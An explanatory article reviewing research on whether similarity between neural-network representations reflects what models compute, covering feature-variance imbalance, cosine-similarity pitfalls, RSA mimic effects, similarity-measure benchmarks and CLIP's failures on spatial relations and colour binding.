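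The network uses the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues computed the average difference between the representations of lists with and without it, then added or subtracted a multiple of this difference. This flipped the network's answer to the hard question for every list, and affected its answers to the easy question only when the change was extremely large. The same procedure worked for the easy feature. Flipping the hard answers took a much smaller change than flipping the easy ones, as expected for a feature that takes up less of the space.

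The order of learning causes part of the imbalance. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and the variance of that feature kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was getting better at the hard question. Training on the hard question first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest of the gap seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can compute "exactly one of X and Y" as "X or Y, but not both", or as "X without Y, or Y without X". The intermediate steps differ, so the variance may be spread over patterns that the simple measure of the hard feature misses. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard question first and counted all the patterns in the four relevant entries.

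Features present in only 10% of the training lists also accounted for less of the variance in the network's representation than equally difficult features present in half of them. Part of this difference would arise even if the network moved its representation by the same amount for both, because a yes/no feature with a frequency of 10% has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, compared with 0.25 for one with a frequency of 50%. Frequency still affects distances, so in a collection with many green backgrounds, greenery could dominate the distances partly because it is common.

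The results for pictures are less uniform. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report an object's colour, texture and shape at once. In plain convolutional networks, colour took up the most variance and was the easiest to learn. In ResNets, which add each block's input back to its output, shape took up the most variance, although colour was still easier to learn. When the pictures had three objects and the networks also had to compare two of them, colour and texture took up more variance than shape in both kinds of network, but these differences almost vanished by the penultimate layer. In the experiments with lists, combining dropout (randomly switching off units during training) with Adam, a common training algorithm, could even make the hard feature take up slightly more variance than the easy one. Because the imbalance varies, a researcher can't correct for it by assuming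 that simple features always dominate.

### Consequences for PCA, regression and RSA

PCA finds the directions with the most variance, so it is especially likely to hide features that account for little of it. In the experiment with lists, a plot of the first two components shows two clean clusters, one for each answer to the easy question, and no sign of the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only these two components, the network still answered the easy question perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better. With more easy features to learn, the hard feature moved to progressively later components, and eventually it was no longer visible in t-SNE plots either.

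Regression has the same weakness. Researchers often compare two systems by predicting the activations of one from those of the other. A model that computed only the easy feature could explain over half the variance in the two-question network's activations and still be unable to do half of that network's task. Lampinen and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders may also neglect weak features, because they are trained to minimize squared reconstruction error, and most of that error comes from the strong features.

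RSA scored a network trained on both questions as very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard question weren't even particularly similar to one another. In a larger comparison, each network computed two features, and some networks with two hard features were more similar to networks that computed only easy features than to others with the same task. The results were much the same with cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance. So a low RSA score between two classifiers doesn't show that they do different things, and a high score may come mostly from features that any network would learn.

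The 2025 paper adds a more extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which allows computing with numbers while they remain encrypted. A toy version can handle addition. To hide 12 and 13, add the secret random numbers 71 and 45 and keep only the last two digits, which gives 83 and 58. A computer that never sees the originals can add these to get 41 (the last two digits of 141). Someone who knows the secret numbers then subtracts 16 (the last two digits of 71 + 45 = 116) and gets 25, the correct sum. The encrypted numbers 83 and 58 are far apart even though 12 and 13 are neighbours, and new secret numbers would change the distance again. Real schemes can carry out any combination of additions and multiplications on encrypted numbers.

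A system can therefore compute correctly and systematically even when the distances between its internal states are unrelated to what those states represent. This shows only that such a system is possible, and Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that such encryption is too slow for many practical uses. They suggest that similar practical limits may push trained networks towards simpler formats. Even if classifiers don't encrypt anything, how close two representations are and how the classifier uses them are separate facts, and a researcher has to establish each of them.

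### Changing the distances but not the outputs

For an ordinary classifier, a little arithmetic is enough to separate the two. In the invented example from the first section, the coordinates were green texture, leafy background and animacy, and the rule "animacy minus 0.5" told animals from plants. Now multiply every animacy activation by 4 and divide the rule's weight on animacy by 4. The vectors become

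- lizard = (3, 2, 4)
- dog = (0, 1, 8)
- fern = (3, 3, 0)

The rule is now "animacy / 4 minus 0.5". It still gives +0.5 for the lizard, +1.5 for the dog and −0.5 for the fern, but the cosines have changed.

| Pair | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|
| lizard–fern | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| lizard–dog | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| dog–fern | 0.32 | 0.09 |

The lizard is now closer to the dog than to the fern. Someone examining the first network would report a suspicious cluster but would find nothing suspicious in the second, although both networks give the same answer to every picture.

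The same thing works for any invertible matrix A, because

Wh + b = (WA⁻¹)(Ah) + b

One can replace each representation h with Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, and adjust the final weights so that the model's outputs stay the same. If A only rotates the space, cosine similarities stay the same too, but stretching or shearing the space changes them. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) therefore recommends relying on quantities that no such change affects. These include whether a linear probe can separate two classes, since the probe's weights can be adjusted in the same way, but not cosine similarities or lists of nearest neighbours.

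In practice, training settles on one version of the space, but not necessarily because of meaning. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied simple linear models that recommend products by multiplying a vector for the user with a vector for the item. In some of these models, training does not fix the scale of each dimension, so the cosine between two items can take arbitrary values. In others, the scale depends on the regularisation, a penalty that keeps the model's numbers small. Steck and colleagues warn that deep networks combine several kinds of regularisation, with unintended effects on the cosines.

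Cosine similarity can be very misleading in older language models. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that in the later layers of several such models, between one and five dimensions accounted for nearly all the differences in cosine similarity between words. In the worst cases, one layer each of BERT and XLNet, removing a single dimension changed which pairs of words looked most alike, and the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones.

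Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the problem comes from the training, not the cosine. Some models, including CLIP, divide every vector by its length before computing the loss, so all the vectors lie on a sphere. Stretching one dimension would generally push them off the sphere, which removes the freedom to rescale that Steck and colleagues describe. Rotations are still possible but don't affect cosines. On the sphere, squared Euclidean distance is exactly 2 × (1 − cosine), so both measures give the same nearest neighbours.

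This is a good defence of comparisons in CLIP's shared space, but it doesn't cover an ordinary classifier. Bouhsine concedes that the problem remains in deep networks trained without such a constraint on the vectors, and that dividing the vectors by their lengths after training doesn't solve it. Constraining vectors to a sphere also only fixes their scale, which doesn't ensure that a feature that matters to the task will change the angle much.

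### Nearly equal outputs from dissimilar representations

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) extends this with a theorem about models whose outputs are almost the same. The theorem covers models that, like an ordinary classifier, end by multiplying the representation by one vector per label and applying softmax. Language models that predict the next word have the same form.

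Suppose two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input. If the first model's vectors also vary enough to fill the space, earlier work proves that its representations are an invertible linear transformation of the second model's. The two versions of the lizard example are related in this way. Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee even approximately this relation, at least when the difference in outputs is measured by KL divergence, the usual measure. Two models can have an arbitrarily small divergence and still have representations that are far from any linear transformation of each other.

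The proof relies on confident models giving very little probability to wrong labels. Suppose one model gives a picture 99.9% for "lizard", 0.09% for "dog" and 0.01% for "fern", and another swaps the last two. The models disagree on whether the picture is more like a dog or a fern, but the KL divergence between them is only about 0.002. With 90%, 9% and 1%, the same swap would give 0.18. Nielsen and colleagues start with a model whose inputs cluster around the label vectors, and rearrange which clusters are neighbours to get a second model. They then lengthen the label vectors in both models, which makes both more confident.

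In their simulation, increasing this length from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The representations didn't change, and their mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for representations that are linear transformations of each other, stayed at about 0.001. Two classifiers can therefore both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still arrange their classes quite differently.

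The evidence that training produces such pairs is weaker. Nielsen and colleagues trained ResNet18 several times on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional representations. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), and their mean canonical correlation was 0.55. But the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, higher than in any of the simulated pairs above, so their outputs were not nearly equal. Also, in two dimensions the ten clusters lie around a circle, where each can have only two immediate neighbours, so some clusters may be adjacent only because there was no better position for them.

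Even so, a researcher who saw only the second network might have searched the data for a fault that brings trucks and horses together, although the first network, trained on the same data, had no such pair. A cluster that appears in only one training run is more likely to come from chance in training than from the data.

Nielsen and colleagues also have a result that supports trusting similarity. They define another distance between outputs, based on how the logarithms of the probabilities vary, which gives weight to unlikely labels. In the invented example, swapping 0.09% and 0.01% changes the logarithms as much as swapping 9% and 1% does. If two models are close enough by this measure, their representations must be similar too. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks (up to 256 units per layer) were closer by this measure and had more similar representations than narrow ones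 (16 units). However, the guarantee was too loose to be informative about the CIFAR-10 networks. It also requires more labels than the representation has dimensions, so it doesn't apply to a classifier with 1,000 classes and a 2,048-dimensional representation.

### Similar distances from different features

The opposite mistake is to assume that two similar arrangements come from the same features. This matters when checking a classifier against people, because a network could match human similarity judgments while relying on a spurious feature. Dujmović and colleagues call this a mimic effect and produced it with a single pixel.

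Researchers trained a VGG-16 network on the normal CIFAR-10 pictures and measured the distances between its ten classes. They then added one coloured pixel to each picture, in a position that depended only on the class, and trained a second network on these altered pictures. If the first network placed two classes close together, their pixels were also close together. The second network learned to use only the pixel, classifying pictures perfectly with it and no better than chance without it. However, on pictures with the pixel, its representational similarity analysis (RSA) score with the normal network was almost as high as the score between two normally trained networks.

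The result was similar for recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a brain area that helps recognise objects. A network that relied entirely on a small patch in each picture matched the similarities between the monkeys' neural responses as well as a network trained on ImageNet and the unaltered pictures did.

In both experiments the researchers chose positions to produce this effect, and other positions gave much lower scores. Dujmović and colleagues argue that a similar coincidence could occur in real photographs because real categories form hierarchies. Dogs and cats, for example, resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and differ from aeroplanes and ships in all three. A network that uses only colour could then produce roughly the same table of similarities as one that uses only shape. This seems plausible for broad categories, although comparing a single pair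 such as lizards and ferns, which share a colour but not a shape, would distinguish the two networks.

The same experiments suggest a remedy, though only for cues that a researcher already suspects. When the test pictures lacked the pixel, the RSA scores were low for every network that relied on it. Dujmović and colleagues call this dependence on the test pictures a modulation effect and present it as a further problem for RSA. But a researcher can use it to check a suspected cue, by removing the cue from the test pictures or adding it to them at random to see whether the similarity depends on it.

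### Patterns that nonsense categories also produce

Researchers can also find structure that their own method created. A well-received paper at ICLR 2025, another machine-learning conference, reported that a language model arranges related concepts in regular shapes. The vectors for the members of a category formed the corners of a polytope, a solid with flat sides, and the direction for a broad concept such as "animal" was at a right angle to the step from "animal" to "mammal". The model seemed to represent hierarchies of meaning with a simple geometry.

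In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis with categories of unrelated words and found the same geometry. Opposites such as joy and sadness were also at right angles, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions. Even an untrained model with random word vectors produced the same patterns.

The main cause is whitening, which stretches and shears the space until the vectors vary equally in all directions. This tends to make almost all of them nearly orthogonal. Whitening the three vectors of the lizard example within their plane puts the lizard, the dog and the fern exactly equally far apart, and it would do the same to any three vectors that do not lie on a line. The high number of dimensions also contributes, because the cosine between two random directions in n dimensions has an average of 0 and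 a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is about 0.02 for the model's 2,048 dimensions. Polytopes arise just as easily, since any three points that are not on a line form a triangle, and any four that are not in a plane form a pyramid.

This objection does not apply directly to unexpected clusters. By the same formula, random directions in a large space are almost never close, so a cosine of 0.9 between lizards and ferns would need some explanation. But a network's representations are not random directions. In the language models studied in *All Bark and No Bite*, a few dimensions pushed the cosines between randomly chosen words towards 1, so a high cosine was little evidence that two words were related. A researcher should at least compare the cosine of a suspicious pair with those of random pairs from the same layer.

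Nonsense categories would also be a useful baseline for the next step, in which people inspect a cluster and name the fault behind it. One could mix randomly chosen groups of classes with the real clusters and see how often inspectors find a convincing explanation for the random groups.

### How well similarity measures track what models do

Lampinen and colleagues don't conclude that researchers should stop analysing representations. The features that dominate the distances usually do affect behaviour. The two-question network's representations resemble those of the easy-question networks because it does part of the same computation. But the imbalance casts doubt on any claim that such an analysis has found everything that matters.

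Strong features also influence what a model learns next. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the finished representations, using labels that the easy and the hard feature predicted equally well. The new classifiers relied mainly on the easy feature. This gives some support to the AligNet designers' concern about reusing a network's representations for other tasks.

The scale of an activation may be less arbitrary than the lizard example suggests. Nielsen and colleagues report that Kornblith and others think a similarity measure should ignore rotations but not stretching, because the relative sizes of activations matter to the task and to how training proceeds. In the original example, a disturbance of 0.5 to the lizard's animacy is enough to bring it to the boundary between animals and plants. After the change of scale, it takes a disturbance of 2. The two networks would therefore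 react differently to noise added at this layer or to further training, but they would react the same way to a change in the picture, because the new scale also multiplies the effect of that change on animacy by 4.

Lampinen and colleagues doubt that better measures would be enough to solve the problem. A measure could ignore how much each direction varies, but it would then count noise as much as signal. The two-question network, for example, has only two outputs, so at most two directions in its penultimate layer can affect them, and all the others are irrelevant. Interventions give stronger evidence, but researchers usually choose what to intervene on with PCA, regression or clustering, so they may never test the weak features. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full description of the system's behaviour and checking which parts of it the known features fail to explain.

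One can also test whether similarity measures track how networks behave. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) ran six tests on 24 measures, using 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. For two of the tests, they trained ten copies of a network that differed only in their random starting points, then checked whether pairs with less similar representations also differed more in accuracy or predicted probabilities. For another, they trained networks with artificial cues to the correct label, which were reliable for some networks and less reliable or uninformative for others. A good measure should rate two networks that learned from equally reliable cues as more similar than two that learned from cues of differing reliability.

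The table shows some of the results for three measures, with ResNet18 on pictures from 100 ImageNet classes and BERT on film reviews. CKA, like RSA, compares two similarity matrices, but it uses their values rather than only their ranks. Jaccard similarity counts how many of an input's nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. The first four rows are rank correlations. In the last two, 1.00 means the measure separated the groups of networks perfectly.

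| Test | RSA | CKA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy, ResNet18 | 0.06 | 0.36 | −0.11 |
| Difference in accuracy, BERT | −0.23 | −0.06 | 0.17 |
| Difference in outputs, ResNet18 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Difference in outputs, BERT | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Reliance on cues, ResNet18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reliance on cues, BERT | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

The measures correlate only weakly with accuracy, and RSA also correlates weakly with ResNet18's outputs. This supports the sceptics, though perhaps less than it seems to, because copies that differ only in their starting points behave much alike and leave the measures little to detect. All three measures perfectly separated image networks that relied on different cues, which is closer to what someone looking for faults needs. The cues in the test pictures did not match the labels, so the confound that Dujmović and colleagues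 exploited could not arise. The same measures were much worse at separating BERT models in this way.

No measure did well everywhere. Averaged over all the tests, CKA came first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity was the best choice for images, although few researchers use it. Its result is mildly encouraging for a search based on nearest neighbours, but ReSi compares whole networks with one another. A measure can do well on it and still reveal little about whether a particular pair of classes, such as lizards and ferns, is close for a bad reason.

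ReSi uses only the last layer before the output, which may explain some of the weak correlations. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) combines the similarity matrices of several layers into one before comparing networks. For BERT, this raised CKA's correlation with differences in accuracy from −0.06 to 0.43. For SmolLM2, a newer language model with 1.7 billion parameters, a related measure reached 0.74 for differences in outputs, compared with 0.57 for the best existing measure. Image networks gained less. The highest correlation with accuracy was 0.38 for ResNet18 and 0.18 for the larger ResNet101, barely above ordinary CKA. The best choice of layers also differed from test to test, and Khandait and Gerken say that no measure, including theirs, performs consistently well.

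## Does closeness mean that the model cannot tell two things apart?

The network that Lampinen and colleagues trained on two questions never confused lists with opposite hard answers, although it placed them close together. CLIP does confuse many of the pictures and captions that it encodes alike. A high cosine is therefore compatible with at least three situations:

- The information is missing. Nothing in the representation separates the two inputs, so no later stage can separate them either.
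- The information is faint. The representation contains it, but it takes up so little of the space that it hardly affects the cosine.
- The information is unread. The representation contains it, but the next stage doesn't use it.

The information that distinguishes two concepts can be both weak and unused by the model. People who call a close pair a fault don't always say which problem they mean, and each needs a different repair.

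### The lizard example again

In the invented example, the first two coordinates stood for greenery and the third for animacy. Suppose a photo of a lizard among ferns gives (3, 3, 1), while the fern is (3, 3, 0). Their cosine is 0.97, compared with 0.51 for this lizard and the dog at (0, 1, 2). The earlier rule, a threshold of 0.5 on animacy, still separates the lizard and the dog from the fern, even though the lizard's animacy is small next to its greenery.

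If the network had no third coordinate, the lizard and the fern would both be at (3, 3), so no rule, however elaborate, could separate the two pictures.

Even with all three coordinates, the next stage can misclassify the lizard if it compares the picture with word vectors, as CLIP does. If "plant" is (1, 1, 0) and "animal" is (0, 0, 1), the lizard's cosine is 0.97 with "plant" and 0.23 with "animal", so the answer is "plant". The threshold classified the same vector correctly, but the cosine gives animacy too little weight.

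In a real network, a small difference is useful only if it is large compared with everything else that varies in the same direction. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.99 are about 0.14 apart. Suppose that other properties of the pictures add random variation along the direction of this difference. A threshold halfway between the two groups is right about 99% of the time if that variation has a standard deviation of 0.03, but only 69% of the time if the standard deviation is 0.14. The cosine is 0.99 in both cases, so distinguishing the two cases requires a probe or some other test of what the later stages can extract.

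### One image encoder, used in two ways

The best-known test of this kind uses What'sUp, a set of 820 photographs of household objects in pairs, such as a mug and a plate. Each pair appears in every arrangement that the set covers, for example with the mug to the left of the plate, to the right of it, on it and under it. The fact that mugs are usually on tables and not under them therefore doesn't help a model.

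The first version of *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings* reports that CLIP's embeddings of photographs showing the same objects in left and right arrangements have an average cosine similarity above 0.99. The reasoning behind the search for CLIP-blind pairs implies that embeddings this close do not preserve the difference between left and right. CLIP does perform at chance on these photographs, but LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same image network with the same weights, is nearly 100% accurate.

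In the later version, *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024), CLIP chooses the caption whose vector has the higher cosine with the picture's. LLaVA-1.5 is shown the picture and asked whether it shows what the caption describes, and the caption's score is the probability that the model answers "Yes". Li and colleagues score pairs of photographs as MMVP does, so guessing gives 25%.

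On the left-right pairs in the first half of What'sUp, CLIP chose the correct caption for 49.0% of the photographs but got both photographs correct in only 1.9% of the pairs. It must therefore have chosen the same caption for both photographs in about 94% of the pairs. One would expect this if the two vectors were almost identical, so the high cosine was a good warning for CLIP's own matching task. LLaVA-1.5 got 93.2% of the same pairs correct.

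However, LLaVA-1.5 doesn't receive the vector that had the high cosine. CLIP's image network divides a picture into 576 patches and produces a vector for each, plus a summary vector for the whole picture. CLIP compares only the summary vector with captions, after a linear projection, while LLaVA-1.5 receives the 576 patch vectors. Li and colleagues therefore retrained LLaVA-1.5 with only the summary vector as input and compared it with a version trained in the same way on the patch vectors. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model got right.

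| Distinction | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 as released | Retrained, patches | Retrained, summary vector only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right, first half | 1.9 | 93.2 | 68.9 | 8.7 |
| On or under | 23.3 | 52.4 | 52.4 | 8.7 |
| Left or right, second half | 10.8 | 97.1 | 78.4 | 4.9 |
| In front or behind | 7.8 | 52.9 | 72.5 | 12.7 |

With only the summary vector, LLaVA-1.5 does about as badly as CLIP. The experiment thus shows that the image network as a whole preserves the difference between left and right, mostly in the patch vectors, and that the cosine of the summary vectors is a poor guide to what the patches contain. It does not show, as is often claimed, that a language model can separate two pictures whose vectors are almost the same. Li and colleagues criticize *Eyes Wide Shut?* for measuring closeness between summary vectors and drawing conclusions about models that receive patches.

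The last column also does not prove that the summary vector lacks the information. CLIP chose the right caption for 61.7% of the "on or under" photographs using a projection of that vector, compared with 54.4% for the retrained LLaVA-1.5. The vector must therefore have contained something about "on" and "under" that the language model had not learned to use. The two versions of LLaVA-1.5 that receive patches also differ by 24 points on left and right in the first half, despite having the same visual input, so some of the weaker version's errors must come from how it uses the patches.

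### What makes the difference

Li and colleagues tried to bring CLIP up to LLaVA-1.5's level by giving it LLaVA-1.5's advantages in turn. They left CLIP's image network unchanged.

They first fine-tuned CLIP on LLaVA-1.5's training data, which contains more than 13,000 captions with phrases such as "on the left". CLIP still got 1.9% of the pairs right in the first half of What'sUp. Adding false captions with "left" and "right" swapped lowered this to 1.0%. Letting the image network change, which they tried with SigLIP, didn't help either. They did not train any model from scratch, so better data might still help if used from the start of training.

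Giving CLIP a weighted sum of the patch vectors instead of the summary vector raised its score to 9.7%. A sum discards the order of the patches, which matters a lot when the question is about left and right. Adding information about each patch's position raised the score to 22.3%, still slightly below guessing. Replacing CLIP's text network with a much stronger one, built from a language model with eight billion parameters, then lowered the score to 10.7%.

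The most informative experiment did the reverse and turned LLaVA-1.5 into a model like CLIP. Li and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 so that its last-layer vector for a picture and a question had a high cosine with the right caption. The converted model compares a single vector per picture with captions by cosine, as CLIP does, yet it was correct on 95.1% of the left-right pairs in the first half and 100% in the second. When they left out the question and asked the model only to represent the picture, its scores fell to 0% and 2%.

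A cosine can therefore separate left from right if the network computes the vector with the question as part of its input. Without the question, the network has to produce a single summary that serves every possible use of the picture, and position apparently gets little weight in it. The same picture's vector can be close to its mirror-image partner's or far from it, depending on the prompt, so closeness is hard to treat as a fixed measure of what a model can tell apart. Li and colleagues chose the question wording that gave the best scores, so the exact figures are somewhat optimistic.

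### How much of MMVP this explains

MMVP tests the original diagnosis more directly than What'sUp because it covers a wider range of visual details, not only positions. Li and colleagues rewrote MMVP's questions as captions and corrected some mislabelled pictures, so their scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. They also used the 135 pairs that *Eyes Wide Shut?* had assembled to test versions of CLIP. All four models in the table use the same image network with the same weights, and random guessing would again score 25%.

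| Model | MMVP pairs | The 135 pairs for CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 14.0% | 20.7% |
| Phi-3-V | 30.7% | 31.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36.0% | 49.6% |
| LLaMA-3-V | 50.0% | 49.6% |

The language models do better than CLIP, but the improvement is much smaller than on left and right. If LLaMA-3-V answered some pairs reliably and the others at random, a score of 50% would mean that it answered about a third of them reliably. For those pairs, the image network had kept the information. For the rest, the image network may have lost the information or the language model may have failed to use it, and these scores can't distinguish between the two. The scores show that the choice of language model matters a great deal, because LLaMA-3-V got 29 more pairs right than Phi-3-V did with the same image network.

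A further test suggests that at least some of the remaining errors occur because the model fails to use visual information it already has. Li and colleagues changed only how LLaVA-1.5 chooses each word of its answer. Their procedure computes the probabilities of the next word with and without the picture, and favours words that the picture makes more likely. This raised LLaVA-1.5's MMVP result by 6%, about as much as adding DINOv2's features had. Because this gain required no new visual information, the gain from DINOv2 is weaker evidence than it had seemed that CLIP's network lacks visual details. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o could describe objects correctly and then answer yes/no questions about them wrongly.

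Language models built on CLIP can also lose information that CLIP uses well. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that these models fail to recognise many rare concepts that CLIP learned from its web data. Their own comparison covers only one version of CLIP and three models that use it.

### Which colour belongs to which object

LLaVA-1.5 succeeds by using the patches, so its results don't show what the summary vector contains. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tests directly whether that vector records which colour belongs to which object, a relation known as binding. CLIP usually seems to ignore binding. Given a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, it is about as likely to choose the caption "a blue square and an orange triangle" as the correct one. CLIP chose the right caption 56% of the time on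 CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes with simple shapes, and 50% of the time on a set of computer-drawn animals. Guessing would give 50%.

For each kind of object, Koishigarina and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict which of eight colours the object was from the picture's vector. Each scene had two objects. The test used only combinations of colour and object that had not appeared in training, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising what a red cube looks like. The probes were right 96% of the time on CLEVR's pictures and 100% on its captions.

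The 12% expected from guessing among eight colours is too low a baseline, because a probe could be right half the time using a vector that recorded both colours in the scene but not which object had which. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore trained networks of the same design to recognise only which attributes were present. Probes on these networks reached 66% for pictures and 85% for captions. For pictures, the gap between 66% and 96% is good evidence that CLIP's vector contains the binding. The gap is smaller for captions, but an accuracy of 100% leaves little doubt that the binding is there too.

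Colour becomes harder to recover from the representations as scenes contain more objects. In CLEVR, the accuracy of the colour probes falls from about 90% to about 60% for pictures but stays above 80% for captions.

In a second test, the researchers used scenes full of green spheres and red cubes and trained a linear classifier to detect whether there was also one red sphere. Its accuracy stayed above 80% with up to 35 objects, while accuracy at matching the pictures to captions stayed at chance. The classifier is unlikely to have relied on a tally of features in scenes with dozens of objects, because it would have had to detect that red things outnumbered cubes by one, and CLIP is poor at exact numbers.

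Koishigarina and colleagues think that matching fails even when both vectors contain the binding, because the picture and the caption store it along different directions. In an invented example, a picture has the vector (1, 0.2, 0), with the binding in the second entry. The right caption is (1, 0, 0.2) and the caption with swapped colours is (1, 0, −0.2), with the binding in the third entry. Both captions have a dot product of 1 with the picture, so they match it equally well. Moving the captions' third entry into second place changes the products to 1.04 and 0.96, so the right caption matches better.

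Their repair, LABCLIP, learns such a rearrangement. It replaces the usual score with

score = f_image · (A f_text)

where f_image and f_text are CLIP's two vectors and A is a matrix. A starts as the identity matrix, which leaves the captions unchanged. Training then raises the score of each true caption and lowers the scores of other captions, including versions of the true caption with the colours or nouns swapped. Nothing in CLIP itself changes. A has about 590,000 entries, compared with 428 million weights in the version of CLIP used for the synthetic scenes. Accuracy on new CLEVR scenes rose from 58% to 95%, and on the computer-drawn animals from 50% to 94%.

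LABCLIP changes only the captions' vectors, so the cosine between any two pictures is the same as in CLIP. Even so, LABCLIP can tell apart pictures that CLIP confused. A search for pictures that lie too close together would flag the same pairs in both systems.

The results on photographs are more modest. With A trained on ordinary captions, accuracy on one standard test rose from 63% to 82% for relations between objects but only from 63% to 69% for their attributes. Retraining all of CLIP on similar examples gave 81% for relations and 71% for attributes, so the small gain on attributes isn't specific to using one matrix. LABCLIP also did slightly worse than CLIP at recognising single objects.

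*Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) would predict a loss of this kind. It proves that if a space like CLIP's represents the basic content of pictures ideally, and a model compares vectors only by cosine, the space cannot also handle binding, spatial relations or negation correctly. One step of the proof is that the vector for a picture of two objects should lie close to the vectors for pictures of each object alone and far from everything else, which places it at the rescaled sum of those two vectors. In the simplest case, where a colour shifts every object's vector by the same amount, a red cube plus a blue sphere gives exactly the same sum as a blue cube plus a red sphere.

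The probes show that CLIP's vectors are not plain sums, because no linear rule could recover the binding from plain sums. The theorem applies to a space that meets every condition exactly, whereas a trained model can violate some conditions slightly and still be right most of the time. Kang and colleagues also conclude that the cosine is the part to replace. In their repair, they compute a cosine for each pair of caption word and image patch, then train a small network to turn this table into a score.

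### Whether CLIP's distances between pictures are unusually bad

Some researchers suspect more generally that the distances between pictures in CLIP are poorly arranged, because its training compares pictures with captions but never with other pictures. This is the intra-modal misalignment hypothesis. If it were true, an unexpected cluster in CLIP might arise merely because the loss doesn't compare pictures with each other.

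The theoretical argument for it starts with one caption. If two pictures both have a cosine of 0.3 with "a photo of a cat", they could lie on the same side of the caption or on opposite sides, so the distance between them seems to be free. Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reply that training compares each picture with a great many captions. In two dimensions, a second caption that points in a different direction is enough to settle the picture's position. In d dimensions, take d captions whose vectors are linearly independent, and let T be the matrix of these vectors, X the matrix of picture vectors and S the table of cosines between captions and pictures. Then

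S = T Xᵀ, so Xᵀ = T⁻¹ S

and the cosines between pictures are the entries of X Xᵀ. Once all the cosines between pictures and captions are fixed, those between pictures are fixed too.

This refutes the claim that the distances between pictures are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they reflect meaning. If captions rarely mention some property, the cosines between pictures and captions may hardly depend on it, and then the distances between pictures will hardly depend on it either.

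The empirical argument relies on several warning signs. One is that CLIP does surprisingly poorly at retrieving pictures of the same animal from a simple collection of cats and dogs. Its mean average precision, which measures how high the right pictures rank, is 87.1 out of 100 when the query is a picture and 99.3 when it is a text. Researchers had taken this gap as evidence of misalignment. Herzog and Wang ran the same test on two models trained on pictures alone, so captions could not explain a low score. DINOv2 scored 81.8 and DINOv3 84.3, both below CLIP's 87.1.

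They think the low scores come from an ambiguous task. Someone could use a photograph of a black cat on a sofa to search for cats, black animals or sofas, and cosine similarity over the whole vector depends on all of these. Labelled examples remove the ambiguity. With one example of each animal, CLIP classified 84.2% of the pictures correctly, and with 16 it classified 99.7% correctly, so the vectors did contain the information that separates cats from dogs.

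Two other supposed warning signs are that cosines between pictures of the same class overlap heavily with cosines between pictures of different classes, and that two pictures generally have a higher cosine than a picture and a caption. Herzog and Wang compared SigLIP with SigLIP 2, whose training also compares views of the same picture. Both patterns were almost identical in the two models, which suggests that a lack of comparisons between pictures in training doesn't cause them. This is weaker evidence than the test with DINOv2, because SigLIP 2 also learns from captions.

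Part of the similarity between pictures comes from a component that all of them share. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, found that CLIP's embeddings of pictures and captions lie on two separate shells, neither centred on the origin. The pictures therefore have a common component, which raises every cosine between them. If this component brings the average cosine to 0.5, subtracting it lowers a cosine of 0.6 to 0.2, so that pair has little in common beyond being pictures. A cosine of 0.99 would only drop to 0.98. The shared component can therefore explain much of the similarity between moderately close pairs, but not the closeness of the left and right photographs in What'sUp.

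Without a comparison model, a researcher can't tell whether a strange pattern comes from the suspected cause or from something all models share, such as the pictures, the ambiguity of the task or the way cosines behave. Someone who thinks ImageNet's labels cause the closeness of lizards and plants should first check whether DINOv2, which was trained without those labels, also places them together. If it does, the labels are probably not the main reason. The pattern could still be harmful, however, because every model tested may share the same fault.

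### What remains of the diagnosis, and which repair fits

*Eyes Wide Shut?* reasoned that if CLIP encodes two visibly different pictures alike, it encodes at least one of them ambiguously, and that models built on CLIP inherit the problem. The first claim holds up fairly well for systems that only compare summary vectors by cosine similarity, such as a search engine that ranks pictures by their similarity to a query. When such a system has to tell left from right, it fails almost exactly as the close vectors suggest. The second claim holds up less well, because a model that receives the patches or learns its own way of using the vector may not have the problem at all.

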